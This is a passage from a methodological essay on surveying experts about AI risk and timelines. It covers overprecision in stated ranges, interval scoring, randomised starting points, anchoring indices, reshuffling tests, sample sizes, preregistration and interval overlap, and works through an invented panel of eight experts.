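Another format divides the whole scale into bands and asks people for the probability of each. For a milestone, the bands might be "before 2030", "2030 to 2034" and so on, up to "never". In three experiments, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* found significantly less overprecision with this method, which forces people to consider every possible outcome.

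Hu and Simmons suspected that the format produced the wider ranges. People who see eight bands may feel obliged to put a few per cent in each, even those they consider impossible. The researchers therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in eight bands, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. All rated their confidence that the prediction was within five points of the result, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and 40 cents if they were right.

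In ten studies by Hu and Simmons, filling in the bands usually raised people's confidence and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower their confidence. Allocating the probabilities seemed to convince people that they had been right all along. If AI experts react the same way, a survey with bands could widen their ranges while making them more confident.

In their football study, people's confidence ratings were modestly correlated with their willingness to bet (0.28), but the widths of their stated 90% ranges were almost uncorrelated with it (−0.05). The students who bet on coloured chips, described in an earlier section, also showed only a weak link between their stated widths and their choices. So two AI experts whose ranges differ in width may not differ much in how sure they are.

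### Informative or right

Ranges come out too narrow partly because listeners prefer narrow ones. Yaniv and Foster describe an experiment in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The participants knew the right answer was 159, but 90% preferred the first estimate, which was wrong but close.

Forecasters may have learned to satisfy listeners who prefer precise answers. Yaniv and Foster point out that a forecaster gets credit for a precise answer immediately but is blamed for a wrong one only later. For an AI forecast about 2060, that blame could be more than thirty years away.

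Their own experiments fit this account. One group gave 95% ranges, a second answered as they would in a casual conversation, and a third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus figure. The ranges were about equally wide in all three groups, as if the instruction to be 95% sure had made no difference. But a person's wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. A listener could therefore use the widths to judge which answers to trust less, but not to estimate how often the true value would fall outside the range.

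*The case for overconfidence is overstated* compares the habit of giving narrow ranges to reading a word automatically when the task is to name the colour of its letters. Automatic reading causes mistakes in that experiment but is useful elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the people who give narrow ranges, but it doesn't help a government that takes "80% sure" literally.

The simplest remedy is to widen the ranges afterwards. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) tries a rule that stretches a range by half on a logarithmic scale. For the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady, a range of 20,000 to 100,000 becomes about 13,000 to 150,000. A rule like this can raise the hit rate, but it adds no knowledge about the question. It may also make the range too wide to be useful. With the factor of 17 from Yaniv and Foster's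 experiment, a ten-year range for an AI milestone would become 170 years long.

MOLE's high hit rates raised the same problem, because its ranges were so wide. Feedback seems to be a better remedy where it is available. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), forecasters became better calibrated after seeing their results, mostly by learning how noisy the data were rather than simply giving extremely wide ranges.

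### Scoring a range

The interval score takes both width and misses into account. For a range from *l* to *u*:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value, or 0 if the range contains it)

Here α is the chance of a miss that the expert accepts, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. (It is unrelated to the α for ambiguity in an earlier section.) Lower scores are better, and at this α each year of width adds one point to the score, while each year by which the range misses adds ten.

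Suppose two experts give 80% ranges for the year when driverless cars first cover more than half of all car miles in the United States. One says 2032 to 2038 and the other says 2028 to 2058.

| Year it happens | Score for 2032–2038 | Score for 2028–2058 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 6 | 30 |
| 2040 | 6 + 10 × 2 = 26 | 30 |
| 2045 | 6 + 10 × 7 = 76 | 30 |
| 2065 | 6 + 10 × 27 = 276 | 30 + 10 × 7 = 100 |

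The narrow range scores better if the milestone arrives in 2040, even though that year falls outside it. The wide range scores better for any later year, so researchers could know the result at the end of 2040 if the milestone had still not arrived. One result would be weak evidence of which expert is better calibrated, so a fair comparison needs many questions. Researchers must also decide in advance how to score "never", for example by counting it as 2100, because otherwise the penalty has no limit.

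An expert gets the best expected score by giving her honest 10% and 90% points. For example, moving her later year from 2058 to 2059 always loses her one point but saves ten if the milestone comes after 2058, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%.

The score also depends on the stated confidence. If the two United Nations estimates are 80% ranges, the narrow one scores 100 and the wide one 250, so the narrow one is better, and 90% of participants preferred it. If they are 95% ranges, each unit of error adds 40 points, so the narrow one scores 370 and the wide one is better at 250. The participants saw no confidence level, so their preference was not a mistake.

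### An event with no hit rate

None of these measures works for the probability of a single catastrophe, because we never observe the true probability and so can't check whether a range contains it. Without hits and misses, we can't calculate a hit rate or an interval score, and "too narrow" can't have the same meaning as it does for a range of dates.

Hemming and colleagues therefore drop the fourth step when they ask about single events, because it would require experts to state their confidence in their own degree of belief. The same difficulty arises when experts judge a given range, as in "How likely is it that your probability lies between 0.5% and 10%?" Questions of this kind were rejected in the section on the meaning of the bounds.

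Researchers can check an expert's range if it concerns something they can observe, such as the best guess she will give when they repeat the survey next year. She might be 80% sure that this guess will lie between 1% and 5%. With a panel of 100 experts, researchers could count how many ranges contained the later guess. The count would show how well experts predict their own changes of mind, which would help in interpreting the study, but it would not show whether the experts are right about AI.

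Asking for each bound separately is easier to apply to AI risk. It takes little extra time, and an expert can search her memory twice for arguments about AI just as she can for facts about Burma. The sampling explanation applies more loosely because experts have no comparable cases to recall, but an expert may recall a few scenarios and treat them as the only ones.

Experts are probably more tempted to give narrow, informative-sounding ranges for risk probabilities than for dates, because no outcome can show that a range for the probability of extinction was too narrow. A range for next year's inflation, by contrast, can soon be checked. A range of 0% to 100% for extinction is equally safe but tells the reader nothing. Hemming and colleagues ask for "plausible" or "realistic" bounds to discourage such answers. In the model question on catastrophe, experts are to give a reason for each bound,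 which readers can at least dispute.

Researchers could also measure each expert's hit rate on AI questions that will have answers within months, such as next year's benchmark scores. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time, readers have some reason to doubt the width of her range for catastrophe too. Widening that range by a correction factor would be arbitrary, because the range has no target hit rate. It is better to publish her hit rate beside her unadjusted bounds.

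## Randomising starting points and measuring their effect

When an expert gives bounds of 0.3% and 3%, neither the expert nor the researcher can tell how much the first value on the screen affected those bounds, because nobody knows what the expert would have said from a different starting value. But the researcher can randomly assign starting values to experts and compare the groups' bounds. With enough experts, a clear difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

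### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Five features of a bracketing survey could plausibly move the bounds, and a computer can draw each one separately for every expert.

| Feature | One arm | Other arm |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.01% | 90% |
| Direction | Lower bound first | Upper bound first |
| Number format | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Order of questions | Catastrophe before milestones | Milestones before catastrophe |
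| Examples | None | Lightning deaths and other rare events |

On a ladder, the first value determines the direction, because an expert who starts at the bottom has to work upwards. To vary the two separately, the interviewer can ask about one randomly chosen value before the ladder begins, then start the ladder at either end.

Question order is among the things to randomise because experts can anchor on their own earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* models an answer in an online survey as a weighted average of the expert's underlying probability, a value that depends on how the form divides the possible outcomes, and two anchors from previous answers.

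Each feature can be randomised independently without recruiting more experts. If 128 experts take part, about 64 see percentages and 64 see fractions, and the same 128 people also split about evenly by first value, so every comparison uses the whole panel. Crossing number format with examples would also test the two combinations that the Forecasting Research Institute left out of its survey of graduates. Detecting whether two features reinforce each other, for example whether a low first value matters more with fractions, takes about four times as many experts as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

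AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes independent draws of this sort in its survey of AI researchers, except that each person keeps either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout, to reduce confusion. Each person should likewise keep either percentages or fractions throughout.

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested several survey features on 106 people, mostly academics and other researchers, who made 772 forecasts of how well three development programmes in Africa would work, measured in standard deviations. The average forecast was 0.17 after an example with a large effect (0.3) and 0.16 after one with a small effect (0.1). The units made no clear difference either. But people whose slider ended at 0.5 averaged 0.12, while those whose slider ended at 1.0 averaged 0.21. Only one person pushed the narrow slider to its end, so the difference was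 not simply due to high answers being cut off.

People who typed their forecasts averaged 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 average for all slider users. But people using the narrow slider gave lower forecasts than those who typed, and people using the wide slider gave higher ones, so DellaVigna and colleagues would have found almost no difference if they had compared only typing with sliders.

Every expert should therefore see the same ends of the scale, unless the researcher varies them on purpose. The wording of the event, the rungs, the stopping rule and the background reading should also stay fixed. If the survey asks for a best guess, it should do so at the same point for every expert, although the placement mattered little in the three online experiments described earlier from *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020).

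### Balancing the arms within each type of expert

Random assignment can still produce unequal groups. Suppose a panel has ten sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and ten concerned experts who put it at 25%, like the two groups that debated AI risk in an earlier study. If a computer randomly assigns them to two arms of ten, one arm gets seven or more of the sceptics in about 18% of draws. With seven sceptics in the low-start arm and three in the high-start arm, the averages differ by 1.0 in base-10 log-odds. This would look like a tenfold effect on the odds even if the starting point had no effect. With seven sceptics in the high-start arm instead, the imbalance could hide a real effect.

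The researcher should draw lots separately within each type of expert, so that five sceptics and five concerned experts start low. Sensible types might be AI safety researchers, other AI researchers and professional forecasters. If an earlier survey recorded the experts' estimates, the researcher can do better by pairing experts who gave similar estimates and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair starts low.

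Balance matters less in large surveys, because large accidental differences between groups are rare with hundreds of people in each. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 269 AI researchers answered a question with fixed dates and 248 answered one with fixed probabilities. The corresponding groups from the public had 385 and 377 people. Most panels on AI risk are much smaller.

### The anchoring index

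In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a way to measure how strongly an anchor affects people's estimates. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without anchors. The 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers became the low and high anchors for a second group. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, reports 53 students in the calibration group, 103 in the anchored group and 15 quantities.

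The anchoring index, used earlier for the rent experiment, comes from this study. It divides the gap between the two groups' median answers by the gap between the anchors, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that people adopt the anchor completely. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, found 0.61 among players of a phone game who forecast quantities such as flight times and share prices. Most of their anchors were real past highs and lows, so it was partly reasonable for players to follow them. The anchors had a stronger effect when the game presented them as a staff member's prediction, which is a good reason to tell AI experts that a computer drew the first value at random.

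For a probability, the index works better in log-odds. With *L* for log-odds:

index = (average *L* in high-start arm − average *L* in low-start arm) / (*L* of high start − *L* of low start)

The researcher calculates it once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds. This version uses averages because they draw more information from a small panel, but medians are safer if anyone answers 0%, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity.

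### An invented panel of eight

Eight experts give bounds on the risk of an AI catastrophe by halving. The program first shows 0.01% to four of them and 90% to the other four.

| Started at 0.01% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% |
| 0.3% to 3% | 3% to 30% |
| 1% to 10% | 1% to 30% |
| 0.1% to 3% | 0.3% to 10% |

The next table averages each arm's bounds in log-odds and converts the averages back to percentages.

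| | Low start | High start | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.23% | 0.98% | 0.62 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Upper bound | 3.1% | 18% | 0.83 | 6.8 | 0.17 |

The two starts are 4.95 apart in log-odds, so the index for the lower bound is 0.62/4.95, or 0.13. Using medians would give 0.15 and 0.17. Because the starts are so far apart, even an index of 0.13 corresponds to a fourfold difference in the odds.

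*Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* argues that taking logarithms before measuring anchoring alters the original data and distorts the result. The choice of scale does matter. In percentage points, the panel's average lower bound rises from 0.375% to 1.325%, a shift of 0.95 points between starts 90 points apart. This gives an index of 0.01, which suggests that the start hardly mattered, even though the average lower bound more than tripled. Researchers who publish the raw bounds let readers calculate the index on either scale.

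### Could the difference be luck?

The four experts who started with the high value may already have been more worried. The researcher can use a reshuffling test to check how easily that could produce the observed shift. The test assumes that the first value makes no difference, so each expert would have given the same bounds in either arm. Eight people can be divided into two arms of four in 70 ways, all equally likely under the random assignment. The researcher calculates the shift for each division and counts how many shifts are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

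The count is 14 out of 70 for the lower bounds (p = 0.20) and 6 out of 70 for the upper bounds (p = 0.09), so neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds at the lower bound runs from a factor of 0.7 to a factor of 25, so the panel's answers are consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

No other division of these eight upper bounds gives a larger shift, but the p-value is still 0.09, because three experts gave the same answer of 10% and swapping them between groups leaves the shift unchanged. Without ties, the smallest possible p-value for eight people split evenly is 2/70, or 0.03. For six people it is 2/20, or 0.10, so a panel of six can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, whatever its members answer.

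If the researcher balanced the arms by type of expert, the reshuffling must follow the same rule and swap people only within types.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used tests like this on forecasts from 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for human-level AI seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, but reshuffling tests found no significant change. A different test, applied to each date format separately, gave a p-value of 0.03 for fixed years and 0.86 for fixed probabilities, so someone who ran only the fixed-years test could have reported a real shift.

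### Does randomising cancel the effect?

Randomising does not remove anchoring from individual answers. The expert who started at 0.01% and gave 0.1% to 1% may have anchored heavily or not at all. Subtracting the panel's average shift from her bounds would be a guess, and testing her susceptibility beforehand would not help much. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that a person's anchoring on one question only weakly predicts their anchoring on another (average correlation about 0.13). At that correlation, an expert would have to answer about 28 anchored questions before her average score was reasonably reliable (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

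Low starting points lower some bounds and high ones raise others. How well these effects cancel in the panel's average depends on where the starting points lie. Suppose each answer is a weighted average in log-odds, with a weight of 0.15 on the starting point, roughly the index in the invented panel.

| Value without anchoring | After starting at 0.01% | After starting at 90% | Average of both arms |
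|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.055% | 0.024% |
| 0.5% | 0.28% | 1.5% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 18% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 58% | 37% |

The pulls cancel almost exactly at 3%, because the midpoint between the two starts, measured in log-odds, is 2.9%. Everywhere else, the average moves towards that midpoint. A group of extreme sceptics would appear more than twice as worried as they are. The expert from earlier sections, with bounds of 0.5% and 10%, would on average give 0.65% and 8.4%, so her interval would be 15% narrower in log-odds. No single pair of starts can cancel the effect for both of her bounds.

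The table also assumes that high and low starting points shift answers equally, which may not be true. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, high anchors had more influence than low ones (24.5 against 18.4 on the study's scale), probably because the possible answers could not go below about zero. The effect also stopped growing once the anchor was far enough from the person's first estimate. If experts dismiss 90% but take 0.01% seriously, the average will be too low. The two effects will also fail to cancel if more people drop out of one arm than the other, or if somebody averages the bounds in percentage points, because the high-start arm will then dominate the average.

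A third arm that is given no first value makes such problems visible. Its members give their two bounds unaided, and the researcher compares each of the other arms with them. The study of foodborne disease makes this comparison with a one-sided index, which divides an arm's shift from the unanchored median by the distance from that median to the anchor. It used official figures in place of an unanchored group because people in its pilot had found it too hard to estimate how common such disease is without a hint. No official figures exist for AI catastrophe, so the third arm has to consist of real experts.

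Suppose the third arm's average lower bound was 0.5%. The low start would have lowered the bound by 0.33 in log-odds, and the high start would have raised it by 0.29. The one-sided indices would be 0.19 for the low start and 0.09 for the high start. The high start's index would be smaller because that start was almost twice as far from 0.5% in log-odds.

Comparing only low and high starts can also miss an effect on the width of experts' intervals. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people about the price of a hotel room in Rome. Some first said whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. People who saw either number gave a narrower distribution of prices than people who saw neither. If starting values also narrow experts' intervals, the intervals in the low-start and high-start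 arms could look equally wide and both be too narrow.

### How many experts are enough

The required number depends on how much experts differ from one another and how small a shift the researcher wants to detect. For two equal arms, the usual approximation is:

experts per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. SD is the standard deviation of the bounds in log-odds.

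A shift of 0.5 is a reasonable target. It multiplies the odds by about three, which is one rung on the ladder, and gives an index of 0.10 when the starting points are 0.01% and 90%. With an SD of 1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 experts per arm.

An SD of 1 fits the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. The middle half of their answers on extinction ran from about 1% to 20%, which implies an SD of about 1.0 if the answers are normally distributed in log-odds. Answers from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament varied more, with an SD of about 1.3, which would require 106 participants per arm. These figures describe best guesses, and lower and upper bounds could have a different spread.

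More moderate starting points would seem less absurd, but they make the shift harder to detect. If experts' best guesses had a median of 5% and an SD of 1 in log10 odds, Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentiles would put the starting points at about 0.5% and 36%. At the same anchoring index of 0.10, the shift would be only about 0.2, and the researcher would need more than 350 experts per arm to detect it.

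### Starting each expert from both ends

Few researchers can recruit 126 experts on AI risk. They can manage with far fewer if every expert answers twice, once from a low start and once from a high one. The differences between experts then mostly drop out, because each expert is compared with herself. With *r* for the correlation between the two answers:

experts in total = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − *r*) × SD² / shift²

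| Both-ends design, SD of 1 | Experts in total |
|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8, shift 0.5 | 13 |
| Correlation 0.5, shift 0.5 | 32 |
| Correlation 0.8, but memory halves the shift to 0.25 | 51 |

The formula gives slightly too low a number for such small panels, so 15 would be safer than 13. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption that a researcher should check in a pilot.

The weakness of this design is that an expert who remembers saying "0.3% to 3%" may repeat it to seem consistent, making the starting point appear harmless. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports a study in which 363 people each saw one low and one high anchor. On the first occasion, the average estimate was 14.9 after the low anchor and 64.4 after the high one. On the second, the effect reversed, with averages of 49.0 after the low anchor and 34.7 after the high one, perhaps because people's first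 answers influenced their second. The difference between the two conditions was 49.5 on the first occasion but only 19.7 when the analysis compared each person's two answers.

Half of the experts, chosen at random, should therefore begin with the low starting point and the other half with the high one. Comparing the two groups' first answers is then an ordinary two-arm experiment, which memory of an earlier answer can't affect, although 13 people are too few for it to settle much alone. If the gap between the groups' first answers is much larger than the gap between each expert's two answers, memory is a likely cause.

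A delay of a few weeks gives experts time to forget their first answer, and other questions in between make it harder to recall. Zhu and colleagues put three surveys with different questions between the two they wanted to compare. But during a long delay, news about AI can change experts' minds, which lowers the correlation and raises the number of experts needed. The first starting value may also still influence experts after the delay. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, a study in a student journal, found that a delay made no significant difference to anchoring.

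Researchers can avoid the memory problem by asking each question only once. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a classroom experiment in which every participant answers several questions, some with high anchors and some with low ones, and a second version of the questionnaire swaps the anchors. According to the chapter, 20 participants are enough. An AI survey could give one expert low starting points for catastrophe and disempowerment and high ones for two other risks, then reverse them for the next expert. Twenty experts will probably be too few, because the chapter's figure depends on anchoring being exceptionally strong, and experts' views on different risks may correlate less than two answers to the same question.

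### What to register in advance

A researcher who compares both the means and the medians of the lower bound, upper bound, midpoint and width has eight chances to find an effect. Publicly registering the study before the survey limits that freedom. Holm (2023) registered five arms of 150 people under the same title as the hotel study, named the mean and the spread as the main outcomes, and marked a second round of questions as exploratory. Holm predicted the direction of the effect on the mean but not on the spread.

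For a bracketing survey on AI risk, the registration should state:

- the exact questions, starting values and other features that vary;
- how the computer assigns experts, and within which types;
- the main outcome, for example the shift in the midpoint of the two bounds in log-odds, and the test for it;
- the smallest shift that would matter and the number of experts needed to detect it;
- when recruitment stops;
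- which answers the analysis will exclude, such as a lower bound above the upper bound;
- how to count a bound beyond the end of the ladder;
- which comparisons are only exploratory.

The rule for recording bounds beyond the ladder can determine the study's result. If one expert in an arm of four says that even 1 in a million is not surely too low, the researcher might record her lower bound as 1 in a million or as 1 in 100 million. The choice shifts the arm's average by 0.5 in log-odds, which is as large as the effect the study is meant to detect.

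### When the arms differ

If the test finds an effect, the researcher should publish each arm's bounds separately, with the index and its confidence interval. It would be wrong to drop the arm with the less plausible answers, because nobody knows the right answer and the researcher's sense of what is plausible may be an anchor too. (Whether the arms' intervals still agree is a separate question for the next section.)

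The next step is to check whether the effect changes a decision. Suppose a government would act on a lower bound above 0.5%. The invented panel's lower bound is 0.98% after a high start and 0.23% after a low one, so the starting point would determine whether the government acts. The panel's average bounds then can't support the decision, and calculating them more precisely wouldn't help. If the government's limit were 0.1%, both lower bounds would be above it and the shift would matter much less.

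After saving the experts' original answers, the interviewer can also repeat the questions with each expert, starting from the other end. If an expert's bounds change, the interviewer should show her both sets and ask which she prefers and why. The experiment still uses her original answer, but her reasons may show whether she treated the first value as a hint.

A future survey on dates might weaken the effect by asking for a full distribution. In the hotel study, the gap between the low and high groups was 2.4 times as large when people stated an average as when they drew the whole distribution. The study didn't test probabilities of single events, so this remedy may not work for the risk of catastrophe.

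When a starting-point effect isn't statistically significant, the researcher should publish the largest effect that the data can't rule out. For the invented panel, "We found no starting-point effect" would be misleading, because the starting point may have shifted the experts' odds by a factor of 25.

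## Checking whether the intervals overlap

The intervals from two arms of a survey can overlap even when their bounds clearly differ, so overlap alone does not show that the arms agree. A bracketing survey calls for three comparisons, and a failure to overlap means something different in each.

| Intervals compared | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| One expert's bounds on a rising run and on a falling run | She contradicted herself, or her answers drifted |
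| Average bounds of the low-start arm and of the high-start arm | The procedure moved the answers |
| Bounds of different experts | The experts disagree about the risk |

### One expert, two runs

On the two-sided ladder, each run stopped at the expert's first hesitation and gave only one bound. To compare the runs, the interviewer needs both bounds from each, so he or she has to continue past that hesitation. The expert answers "too low", "I cannot say" or "too high" to each value until she says "too high" on the upward run or "too low" on the downward run.

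| Value | Rising run | Falling run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Too low | Not asked |
| 0.3% | I cannot say | Not asked |
| 1% | I cannot say | Too low |
| 3% | Too high | I cannot say |
| 10% | Not asked | I cannot say |
| 30% | Not asked | Too high |

This expert's interval is 0.1% to 3% on the way up and 1% to 30% on the way down. A simple measure of how well two such intervals agree is

overlap = shared width / total width

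with both widths in log-odds. *Measuring agreement on linguistic expressions in medical treatment scenarios* (2020) uses the same ratio for pairs of intervals. The shared part, from 1% to 3%, is 0.49 wide. The total, from 0.1% to 30%, is 2.63 wide, so the overlap is 0.49/2.63, or about 0.18. On the percentage scale it would be only 0.07, because the values between 3% and 30% take up most of that scale.

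An overlap of 0.18 is low, but the expert hasn't contradicted herself, because wherever her two runs differ, she was sure in one and hesitated in the other. Each interval lies towards the end of the ladder where its run began, as it would if she had anchored on the first values.

An expert might be sure in the rising run that the risk is above 3%, and sure in the falling run that it is below 1%. No probability satisfies both, so the overlap is zero. Whenever the overlap is zero, the expert has ruled out some value as too low in one run and as too high in the other, either directly or by implication. Anchoring would have put the rising run's interval below the falling run's, but here it is above, so this expert more likely kept repeating the same answer out of habit.

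Intervals that only touch, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, also have an overlap of zero. *Similarity measure for aggregated fuzzy numbers from interval-valued data* (2020) counts them as having no agreement. This suits bracketing because the expert has ruled out each bound. In this example, she called 1% too high in one run and too low in the other.

Until the interviewer has asked the first expert again, it is safer to record her interval as 0.1% to 30%, which includes every value that at least one of her answers allowed. Recording only the shared part, 1% to 3%, would give a less consistent expert a narrower interval, as if she knew more.

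Sometimes an expert's bounds change because she has become stricter about the word "sure". Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, notes that someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably give 0.55 to 0.85 with more confidence, and might give 0.65 to 0.75 with less. Nau therefore attaches a confidence weight to every bound and defines the weight through limits on betting stakes. A survey on AI risk doesn't need the weights, but the link between width and confidence helps to interpret a mismatch between runs. If one run's interval lies inside the other's, the expert may only have changed her standard. The intervals in the table are about equally wide but lie in different places, so a change of standard can't explain the mismatch.

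### Why overlap alone is a weak test

In the invented panel of eight, the average bounds were 0.23% and 3.1% in the low-start arm, and 0.98% and 18% in the high-start arm. The two intervals share the values from 0.98% to 3.1%, with an overlap of 0.26. Reporting only that they overlap would be accurate, but it would omit that the higher start raised the odds at both bounds several-fold.

The measure also depends heavily on how wide the intervals are. If two intervals both have width *w* and one lies a distance *s* above the other, then, as long as *s* is smaller than *w*:

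overlap = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*)

Here is the overlap when a higher starting point raises both bounds by 0.5 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about three.

| Width of each interval in log-odds | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.78 |

The starting point has the same effect in every row, but the overlap ranges from zero to more than three quarters. A panel of experts who give wide intervals will therefore seem to resist anchoring better than a panel who give narrow ones.

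*Age Recommendation from Texts and Sentences for Children* (2023) scores predicted age ranges by this ratio and lists the same weakness: a large error on a wide range counts no more than a small error on a narrow one. It also notes that two ranges that don't overlap get the same score however far apart they are. As a remedy, it multiplies the mismatch (one minus the overlap) by the average width of the two ranges. In the table above, that would give scores from 0.50 to 0.89, so the width would still matter. For bracketing, reporting how far each bound moved is simpler.

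An interval from 0% to 100% overlaps with every other interval, and people do sometimes give one. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, asked 99 Australian students for the lower and upper probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of marbles of unknown colours, and 59 answered 0 and 1. This is a sensible answer from someone who knows nothing about the bag, and one leading theory of imprecise probability recommends it. These 59 intervals overlap perfectly, but that doesn't show that the students agreed about the marbles.

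### Overlapping confidence intervals

Another easy mistake is to confuse experts' intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval around an arm's average shrinks as the panel grows, because it shows only how precisely the survey has measured that average, whereas the width of an expert's interval doesn't depend on how many others take part.

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant, though analysts often take overlap to mean that there is no difference. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap between confidence intervals* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares this habit with the standard significance test. If both averages have the same standard error, their 95% confidence intervals separate only when the averages are 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. In the standard test,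 the difference is significant at only 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors, because the errors in the two arms are independent and rarely push the averages apart by their full amounts at once. At any distance between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors, the intervals overlap and the difference is significant.

Suppose 63 experts start low and 63 start high, and the lower bounds in each arm have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds.

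| | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|
| Average lower bound | 0.25% | 0.63% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.14% to 0.44% | 0.36% to 1.1% |

The confidence intervals overlap from 0.36% to 0.44%, but the averages differ by 0.40 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.18 and a p-value of 0.02. Someone who checked only for overlap would have missed a starting-point effect that multiplies the odds by 2.5.

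Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives a rule of thumb for reading such figures. When two independent 95% confidence intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. When they overlap by about half an arm, the distance from the average to one end of an interval, it is about 0.05. So a gap between the intervals indicates a significant difference, but an overlap alone doesn't show whether the difference is significant. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, make recommendations for using overlap where no standard test exists. In a survey with random starting points, the researcher can always use a standard test, the reshuffling test.

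### Testing whether the arms are close enough

As the invented panel showed, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the arms agree. To support a claim of agreement, the researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin set at the smallest shift that would matter. The margin can be the 0.5 shift in log-odds used earlier to calculate the panel size.

The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the shift between the arms. If the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5, the arms are equivalent within the margin. The figure is 90% because the procedure amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a shift of +0.5 or more and one against a shift of −0.5 or less. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 1.

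| Experts per arm | Observed shift | 90% confidence interval | p-value for a difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | 0.57 | Close enough |
| 63 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 | 0.09 | Undecided |
| 63 | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.02 | An effect, perhaps large enough to matter |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.002 | An effect, but too small to matter |

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the top two rows, although only the first is evidence of agreement. It would also find a significant difference in the last row, even though the starting point multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and the researcher has already decided to tolerate anything less than a factor of three.

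The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone who gets the result in the second row can decide afterward that 0.6 was the right margin. Both bounds should pass, because a starting point could raise the upper bounds without changing the lower ones.

Many panels have too few experts to establish agreement. If the starting point has no effect, about 69 experts per arm give an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.5. If it shifts the bounds by 0.2, the same chance requires close to 140 per arm. The invented panel of eight could not have passed, because the 90% confidence interval for its lower bounds extends 0.61 on either side of the observed shift and would have crossed the margin even if the two averages had been identical.

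### When experts share no value

The simplest way to compare experts is to check whether any probability lies in everyone's interval. If the highest lower bound is below the lowest upper bound, the values between them are acceptable to every expert. In the invented panel, the highest lower bound is 3% and the lowest upper bound is 1%, so no probability lies in all the intervals.

One outlier is enough to produce this result, and a large panel will almost always have one. Counting how many intervals cover each value is more informative. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) does this for survey answers that people give by drawing an ellipse on a scale. In one part of that study, 40 people reproduced ranges of animal lifespans from a chart, and their answers were close to the originals in both position and width. So people can convey an interval accurately when they have a definite one in mind.

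| Values | Low-start experts (of 4) | High-start experts (of 4) | All (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% to 3% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3% to 10% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% to 30% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Six of the eight experts accept values between 1% and 3%. The high-start experts all accept values between 3% and 10%, while the low-start experts have no value in common. The researcher should therefore look first for disagreement among experts with the same starting point. The widest gap in the panel is between an expert who gave 0.1% to 1% and one who gave 3% to 30%, but they had different starting points, so part of that gap may come from the procedure. The expert who gave 0.1% to 1% also shares no value with a low-start colleague who gave 1% to 10%, and the starting point can't explain that disagreement.

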